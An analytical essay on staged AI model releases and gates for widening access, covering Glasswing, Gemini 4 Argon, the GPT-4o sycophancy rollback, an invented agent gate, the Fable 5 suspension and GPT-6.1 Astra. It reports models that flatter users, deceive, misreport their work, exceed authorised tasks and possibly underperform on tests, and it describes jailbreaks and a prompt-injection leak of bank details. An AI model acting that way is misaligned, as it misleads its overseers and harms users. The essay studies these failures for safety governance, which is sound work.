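By early June 2026, the roughly 50 initial partners in Project Glasswing had used Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 high-severity or critical software flaws, according to Anthropic. The partners were mostly working on their own code, and earlier testers could not have found flaws in code that only the partners could see.

The count is good evidence that the model can find flaws, but it doesn't show that the model would be safe to release to the public. If the partners had found 100,000 flaws instead, the programme would have been even more successful, but a criminal with the same model would also have been more dangerous. A higher count is therefore a reason to get the model to defenders quickly and to keep it away from everyone else.

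A company deciding on a public release needs different numbers, such as how often its safeguards stop an attacker and how often the model takes an action that nobody authorised. The partners weren't trying to attack strangers, so their work provides almost no evidence about the safeguards. A total of successes also doesn't show how many false reports the model produced. The count may overstate how much the model would help someone attack private software, because the partners could show it their source code. This concern doesn't apply to open-source projects, whose code anyone can read.

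Anthropic interpreted the result similarly. It wrote in June that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. In response to the findings, it instead expanded access through Glasswing and decided to gradually shift its help from finding flaws to getting them repaired.

Google also reported mostly successes with Gemini 4 Argon. At the wide release on 13 October, two weeks after the limited stage began, Google said its teams had submitted over 35% more code written by agents while using Argon, and had reversed nearly a third fewer changes. According to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers*, Chrome engineers had used it to reorganise hundreds of files in a codebase of about 40 million lines. CNA's *Google launches flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon for developers, businesses* lists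 Deloitte, LexisNexis and Ambience Healthcare among the early customers.

The fall in reversed changes is mildly relevant to safety, since engineers often reverse a change because it broke something. But this result came from Google's staff, who could have used Argon without a limited release.

Google also said it had built Argon to respect system boundaries, ask a person before doing anything irreversible and be honest about missing or negative results, according to Gulf News' *Google launches Gemini 4 Argon AI model for developers, businesses* (2026). Financial Express' *Google launches Gemini 4 Argon with focus on coding* (2026) adds that Google had evaluated it for malicious use, prompt injection and misalignment. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Advanced AI Reasoning Capabilities*, from the cryptocurrency news site CoinGape, gives a 0.7% success rate for prompt injections, apparently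 when an attacker could make up to 15 attempts and adapt each one. The article doesn't report the starting rate or when Google measured the improvement.

None of these claims shows what Google learned between the two dates. Google had said at the start that it was adjusting Argon's guardrails with feedback from early testers, which suggests that something changed. But coverage of the wide release by CNA, Digital Trends and Engadget (*Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app*) mentions no safety problem found by an early user and no change Google made because of one. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists Argon's card, which covers its safety testing and limitations, as updated on the day of the wide release, but the date alone doesn't show which results came from the limited stage.

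CNA also reports that Google gives vetted defenders in its Fairwind Program a version of Argon without its cyber guardrails, so they could not test the guardrails in the public version. Google DeepMind describes Fairwind mainly as a way to give defenders a head start, which doesn't require test results. Google had also decided before the limited stage which customers would come next. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* reports that it planned to begin with paid API customers and subscribers to its most expensive plan but had set no public date, which left it free to wait if it found a problem. It isn't clear whether Google found any problems or would have waited if it had.

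### The GPT-4o update that users liked

A limited trial can also lead a company to release something it shouldn't. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

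*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes several ways OpenAI had tested the update. The results of its automatic tests generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The people who tried the update seemed to like it.

Some of OpenAI's own expert testers, who talked to the model before launch, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but OpenAI's release process had no test for it. OpenAI launched the model because the other results were good, despite the vague warning from a few experts.

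OpenAI later called this "the wrong call" and explained that it had rewarded the model during training partly based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so this probably made the model more agreeable. OpenAI then judged the A/B test partly by the same ratings, so the results were less informative than they looked and could not show whether the model's answers deserved users' approval.

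OpenAI needed to test for sycophancy directly, for example by having two people with opposite opinions ask the same question and checking whether the model agreed with both. A developer can run that test before any release. A larger trial would only have given OpenAI a more precise measure of how much users liked being flattered. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* treats the missing sycophancy tests and the testers' warnings as signs that OpenAI released the update too early.

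OpenAI reacted quickly once the public had the model. It monitored early use over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The wide release revealed in three days a problem that the small trial had missed, but the public was using the faulty model in the meantime.

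Afterwards OpenAI promised to let problems such as deception and unreliability block a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B test looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also planned an extra "alpha" stage for some updates, in which volunteers would give direct feedback before launch. Volunteers who can explain what bothers them should be more useful than users who can only click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, although some volunteers will also like flattery.

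### How the cases compare

In this table, "before" means before any early user had the model, or before the A/B test in the case of GPT-4o.

| Case | Main finding | Who found it | Could testing before have found it? | Did it change the release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Little visible misuse; convincing fake news; extremists could adapt the model | OpenAI monitored misuse; partners did the studies | Yes for the studies, no for real misuse | It supported going ahead; no known delay |
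| DALL·E 2, 2022 | Few confirmed violations; biased images | OpenAI and early users | Bias, yes; the rate of violations, no | Better filters and more varied images; effect on the pace unclear |
| GPT-4V, 2023 | False descriptions; demand for descriptions of faces; unreliable medical answers | Early users and outside red-teamers | Mostly, but probably not the demand for faces | Yes: more refusals, and planned face descriptions for blind users |
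| Claude for Chrome, 2025–26 | Hidden instructions could take over the agent | Anthropic, before the pilot; the sources of later attacks are mixed | Yes for the main danger | Yes: limited users and permissions at first; the pilot's own effect is unclear |
| Glasswing, 2026 | More than 10,000 serious flaws in software | Early users | The ability, yes; most of the individual flaws, no | Yes: more defenders and more help with repairs, but no public release of Mythos Preview |
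| Argon, 2026 | Mostly gains in productivity | Google's staff and early users | Much of it, yes | Google said it was adjusting guardrails; no specific change reported |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Users liked it; experts felt something was off | A/B test users and OpenAI's own testers | Yes, with a test for sycophancy | Yes, for the worse: users' approval outweighed the warning |

The public record has too little detail to judge whether Argon's two weeks of limited access made it safer. To settle that, Google would have to publish what it changed between 30 September and 13 October and who prompted each change. The same lack of detail makes it hard to attribute Anthropic's better defences to the Claude for Chrome pilot. Anthropic could help by listing the attacks it first saw in real use, with dates.

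The published figures for DALL·E 2 and GPT-4V lack context. Reviewers confirmed 30% of DALL·E 2's flags, but the figures don't show how many violations went unflagged. OpenAI could have estimated that number by having reviewers check a random sample of unflagged images. For GPT-4V, it could have published how often people asked for medical advice and how often the answer was wrong.

Almost all of these accounts also come from the developers, who choose what to publish. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update is the most candid about a decision to release, and OpenAI wrote it after millions of people had seen the failure. If a limited trial had caught it, OpenAI might have mentioned it in one line of the release notes, or not at all. Successes of limited access are therefore probably harder to find than failures, and so are warnings that a company ignored without anyone outside noticing.

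## Deciding whether to widen, hold or withdraw access

Before a limited release begins, a company can publish its conditions for widening access so that outsiders can later check whether it kept to them. Without such conditions, it can widen access after two weeks without reported problems and say the evidence was sufficient. Written conditions also help staff who want to wait, because those staff can point to a rule their colleagues accepted before anyone knew the results.

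For a rule on widening access to be usable, the company has to name the evidence it needs, set a minimum amount of use and time, and say who decides. It also has to commit to admitting nobody new while a required result is missing.

### A gate for an invented model

Imagine Heron, an agent that reads and sends email and edits files for office workers. Its developer has chosen 50 companies as early users and wants to open Heron to every paying customer afterwards. Before the first company gets access, the developer publishes this gate:

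| Part of the gate | What the developer commits to |
|---|---|
| Use and time | At least 60 days and 300,000 tasks, from at least 40 companies, all on the version it means to release |
| Incidents | No severe incident, meaning that Heron sends confidential data to an outsider or destroys work the user can't restore |
| Detection | Monitoring catches at least 90 of 100 failures that staff plant in test accounts |
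| Outside test | An independent tester tries 1,000 attacks with hidden instructions, and at most 3 succeed. If 4 to 10 succeed, the tester tries 2,000 more, and at most 19 of the 3,000 may succeed |
| Legitimate work | Safeguards wrongly stop fewer than 1 task in 200 |
| Who widens access | The head of safety, a board member with no role in sales, and someone the tester names; all three must agree |
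| Who can stop it | Any safety engineer on duty can switch off a feature without asking |
| Missing results | No new users until the results arrive. After day 120, Heron loses the feature that the missing test concerns |

The developer needs minimums for both tasks and days because a few busy customers could produce 300,000 tasks in a week, and a week of use wouldn't show what happens in the second month. If the tasks were independent, 300,000 without a severe incident would put the rate below 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. Because the tasks aren't independent, the gate also requires 40 companies.

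The limits on successful attacks are based on Heron's calculated chance of passing at different true attack success rates. If hidden instructions succeed against Heron in 1% of attempts, it has about a 3% chance of passing, counting both rounds. If they succeed in 0.3% of attempts, it has about a 65% chance of passing the first round and will almost certainly pass by the second. The rule includes the second round from the start, so nobody can keep ordering tests until one looks good.

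Choosing 1 in 100 as the rate to worry about is a judgment call, and a bank might want a much lower rate. If all three people must agree, one overcautious person could keep a useful tool from everyone else. The developer could let two of the three approve access for another 50 companies and require all three only for the wide release.

### Three ways the trial could go

In the first version, Heron has completed 410,000 tasks at 46 companies by day 60 without a severe incident. Monitoring caught 94 of the 100 planted failures, 2 of the 1,000 attacks worked, and the safeguards wrongly stopped 1 task in 300. The panel approves the wide release. The developer still admits customers over several weeks, because some members of the public will try to misuse Heron, unlike the 46 companies.

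In the second version, everything is the same except that 6 of the 1,000 attacks worked. That rate of 0.6% is below 1%, but a model with a true rate of 1% would do at least that well about 13% of the time, so the tester runs the second round. Another 8 attacks work, making 14 in 3,000, and Heron passes on day 81. Meanwhile, a law firm reports a missing folder, and nobody can tell from the logs whether an employee asked Heron to delete it. The firm restores the folder from a backup, so under the definition this was not a severe incident. If the developer had written only "no serious problems", the panel could have had a long dispute over whether the missing folder counted.

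In the third version, Heron reads an invoice containing hidden instructions on day 20 and emails 400 people's bank details to a stranger. The engineer on duty switches off outgoing email for all 50 companies within an hour. The developer tells the affected company that day and the other 49 the next morning, and searches its logs for the same trick. The repair takes ten days. For two weeks after that, a person has to approve every email. The 60 days then start again because the repaired Heron is a new version, so the earliest wide release is now day 104.

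The developer has lost 44 days of sales, and some of its staff will want to describe the leak of bank details as moderate. They would find that hard because the gate defines a severe incident by what happened, not by how much it cost.

### How quickly access widened in 2026

| Model | First outside users | Wider access | Interval | What the interval could show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, then Fable 5 | Glasswing partners, 7 April | Fable 5 for general use, 9 June | 63 days | What a related model with fewer safeguards could do for defenders |
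| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 20 approved partners, 26 June | General availability, 9 July | 13 days | Common faults and blocked legitimate work |
| GPT-6 Astra | Selected organisations, 3 September | More paying users, reportedly 4 September | 1 day | Whether the service coped with its first customers |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Selected testers, 30 September | Paying users and developers, 13 October | 13 days | Common faults and blocked legitimate work |
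| GPT-6.2 Astra | No separate limited stage | Paying users, 17 November | None | Nothing |

Both 13-day intervals contained nine weekdays, less than half of the 20 business days that the EU's Code of Practice treats as appropriate for most tests. If each of Sol's 20 partners ran 200 tasks a day, they would have run 52,000 tasks in 13 days. OpenAI would almost certainly have seen a fault that occurred once in 1,000 tasks, but would more likely than not have missed one that occurred once in 100,000.

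The preview was long enough for one of its stated purposes, which OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) describes as finding out whether the safeguards let legitimate users finish normal work. Twenty busy customers can establish that within two weeks, but their use can't show how the safeguards hold up against attackers.

Evidence about attackers came from outside testers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), four private red-teaming organisations started work on 3 June, 23 days before the preview. They could see how the safeguards classified each request and read the reasoning of the model that monitored conversations. OpenAI fixed everything they found before the public launch. AISI had similar access and in every round found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks, often within hours. These are techniques that work across many forbidden requests. OpenAI fixed the specific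 jailbreaks, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

When OpenAI opened Sol to the public, a skilled outside team thought it could probably break the safeguards again. OpenAI had reasons to go ahead. Real attackers can't see the monitor's reasoning, account-level monitoring might catch them after a successful jailbreak, and in OpenAI's tests Sol could not complete an attack on a well-protected target by itself. But when OpenAI announced the preview, it did not name any result that would keep Sol restricted. Quartz reports that Sam Altman told staff he hoped for a public release a "couple of weeks later", and OpenAI released Sol publicly 13 days into the preview.

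OpenAI had also planned Astra's next step before any customer had used it. On the day of the limited release, Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT customers and API developers would get the model "in the coming days". The limited stage therefore served more to stagger access than to test the model, because nobody can collect, reproduce and fix many faults in a day. The short interval doesn't mean that Astra was untested, since OpenAI had delayed it earlier to add safety tests. But on 9 September, when many more people had the model, OpenAI was still clarifying which of its alignment tests it had built after training.

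In its known statements about Argon, Google named no result it was waiting for. Anthropic came closest to publishing a condition when it wrote in June that a general release would have to wait for highly robust safeguards. The same month, it released Fable 5 with what it considered its strongest safeguards so far. It later cited thousands of hours of red-teaming in which nobody found a universal jailbreak. This red-teaming is better evidence than OpenAI had for Sol, but Anthropic doesn't appear to have said beforehand how robust the safeguards had to be.

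### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. It also gave a small number of Glasswing partners access to Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday, Anthropic received a government order to keep both models from all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Quartz reports that the company had roughly 90 minutes' notice. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality that quickly, so it cut off every user.

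In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complains that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main backers. They had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model the company tried could write the same demonstration, including the older and much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, an attacker gained nothing from getting past Fable's safeguards in this way.

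Many security experts agreed with Anthropic. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* quotes Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, as saying that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the order. He had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk that other public models, including Chinese ones, didn't already pose.

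*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government feared hostile actors could get round the guardrails. That concern was reasonable, because Anthropic itself considered the model better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Any way past the guardrails deserved a quick investigation. But Amazon's technique was narrow, and the US government had helped red-team Fable's safeguards before the launch. On the public evidence, the experts' case is stronger than the government's, although most of that evidence comes from Anthropic.

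On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Foreign members of Glasswing had to wait longer for Mythos 5.

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic says the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought that of the old ones too, it is hard to see why Fable had to be offline for more than two weeks.

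The suspension confirmed that a company can end API access within hours. It also showed that a company that can't separate one group of users from another has to cut off more people than necessary. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers to consider whether they need a way to establish users' nationality, but collecting passports from hundreds of millions of people would create its own problems. A gate could instead allow smaller steps, such as turning off Fable's help with software flaws while leaving its other abilities available.

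Anthropic has since started drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would measure how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker needs to use it, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. The scale would be a good basis for deciding between a repair and a withdrawal, but someone other than Anthropic should do the scoring, because Anthropic started drafting the scale after a decision that the company opposed.

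### Government-approved customers

OpenAI started its preview of GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request on the day Mythos 5 began to return. Quartz reports that the White House's offices for cybersecurity and for science policy made the request because the government wanted to test the security of new models before they became widely available. Officials considered Sol about as capable as Mythos 5. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, met Altman to check that agencies across the government had examined and approved the model.

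OpenAI replied that government control over access shouldn't become "the long-term default". It argued that the arrangement kept the best tools from developers, businesses, defenders and foreign partners. OpenAI also wanted to sell Sol to those groups, but its point about defenders doesn't depend on that interest.

The government's reasons support testing Sol, but they don't explain why officials had to approve customers one at a time. An agency could have examined the model no matter which 20 companies were using it. Officials may know things about a customer that OpenAI doesn't, such as a hidden foreign owner, and that could justify letting them object. It would be a weaker reason to require approval of every customer, especially when the voluntary framework under June's executive order was unfinished and a rejected company had no published standard to meet.

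OpenAI did not object to a limited stage in itself, and gave as a reason for a phased release that benchmarks couldn't capture every way of using the model. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if it uses a transparent process set out in law. Both companies therefore seem to disagree with the government mainly about who decides and by what rules.

The two June decisions are hard to reconcile under a single rule. The government had Fable 5 withdrawn because of a narrow jailbreak, and four weeks later Sol became publicly available although AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing. AISI had information that real attackers lack, which may justify the difference. Noqta also reports that CAISI did additional safety tests on Sol during the preview, which may have reassured officials. But nobody has published a standard that accounts for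 both decisions.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra before anyone outside the company could use it. It had planned to release the model in October, but announced on 28 September that it would not, because the model had done badly in internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and went beyond its authorised tasks without checking with the user. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it used external tools when doing so was unsafe.

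Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model had become less prone to "model laziness", or giving up before finishing a task. This improvement may help to explain the other findings, because an agent that works harder to get past obstacles may also get past some that its user put there deliberately. Early users would have liked the persistence, and many wouldn't have noticed that the model's account of its work was wrong. A limited release of GPT-6.1 might therefore have produced mostly good reviews.

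OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after that announcement. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that subscribers to several paid plans had it from the first day. In an internal test based on recent flaws in Chrome and its V8 engine, the model ran its own code in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI responded by tightening the default limits on cyber help, and admitted that the new model was less useful than the old one even for permitted security work. OpenAI thus gave the public a more capable model but less access to its most dangerous ability, which is a reasonable way to widen access when only one ability is worrying.

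The results on honesty are less reassuring. GPT-6.2 did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 partly because of how that model reported its work. Leaving out an obstacle is perhaps less serious than misreporting an action, and GPT-6.2 may have been much better than GPT-6.1 overall. But OpenAI has described its standard only as a "bar" and given no number, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 met the standard that GPT-6.1 missed or OpenAI lowered it.

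GPT-6.2 also showed more signs of recognising tests. OpenAI's own biology tests found little progress, but an outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Thezvi suspects that the model sensed a test and did worse than it could, though the two sets of tests may have measured different things. If a model underperforms when it suspects a test, a gate that requires a low score for dangerous ability could open for the wrong reason. A careful developer could treat a low score as missing whenever the model often suspected a test, which under Heron's rules would leave access unchanged.

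### Why unfinished tests lose urgency

Before launch, a developer has good reason to finish the required tests because it can't earn anything from the model until it does. After launch, the model is already bringing in money, and a test can only reduce that income. Suppose a model on general sale earns $1 million a day, and a remaining test costs $200,000 and has a one-in-ten chance of finding a flaw that would take the model off sale for three weeks. Counting lost sales, running the test costs the developer $2.3 million on average. Skipping it costs nothing at first, and if the flaw harms someone, customers may bear much of the loss.

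A developer that cares about its reputation may decide that the test is worth the money, because a flaw that somebody else finds first would damage that reputation. But the people who would run the test will also have new work. By the time a twelve-week test of one model is finished, the company may be busy testing the next. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5.6, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 within five months.

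A model also becomes harder to withdraw as customers start to depend on it. Engadget reports that Google offered Argon at half price until 30 November, which gives developers a reason to build on it early. OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 with fairly little disruption because nobody had built anything on it and customers still had GPT-6 Astra, the model it was meant to replace. Anthropic, by contrast, had to apologise to customers when it cut off Fable.

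It is hard to know how much money affected Anthropic's reaction. Bove relays a Politico report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily. Anthropic had recently filed to go public, and a company in that position doesn't want to withdraw its best product. But Anthropic also thought the jailbreak was trivial, in which case refusing was reasonable whatever the financial stakes. Bove points out that the share sale also gave Anthropic a reason to cooperate, because investors would worry about a government that might switch off its models at any time.

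OpenAI also had commercial reasons to move quickly. Bloomberg (2026) notes that GPT-6.2 came out days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The timing doesn't show that OpenAI cut any test short, but a gate has to hold up under this kind of pressure.

American drug regulation has had this problem for decades. Since 1992 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to give "accelerated approval" to drugs for serious illnesses based on early signs, such as a shrinking tumour. The company can sell the drug at once but must run further trials to confirm that patients benefit. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department reported that 104 of the 278 accelerated approvals granted by the end of 2021 still had unfinished confirmatory trials. For 35 of these, at least one trial was past its original completion date,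 and four were more than five years late. From 2018 to 2021, the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid spent over $18 billion on drugs whose trials were overdue.

The companies were only partly to blame for the delay, because once a drug is on sale, patients have less reason to join a trial in which they might get a placebo. Researchers studying an AI model's slow effects will have the same difficulty after a wide release, when they will struggle to find similar people who don't use it. They need to recruit a comparison group during the limited stage, while most people still have no access.

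Congress changed the rules in December 2022. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves the drug, companies must report progress about every six months, and the FDA has a faster procedure for withdrawing approval. An AI developer could adopt the first two rules without waiting for a law, by starting its slow tests before the limited release and publishing a progress report on each. The rule that removes a feature from Heron after day 120 partly serves the same purpose as the faster withdrawal procedure. It also gives the sales staff a reason to want the tests finished, because an overdue test costs the developer money.

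The comparison has limits. A drug stays the same during its trial, while developers keep changing their models. The FDA also decides whether a company may sell a drug, whereas in the United States an AI developer usually judges its own model. Even an independent regulator with a clear result can be slow to withdraw approval. The FDA granted accelerated approval in 2011 to Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth. Its confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the manufacturer contested the withdrawal, and the FDA did not end the approval until April 2023.
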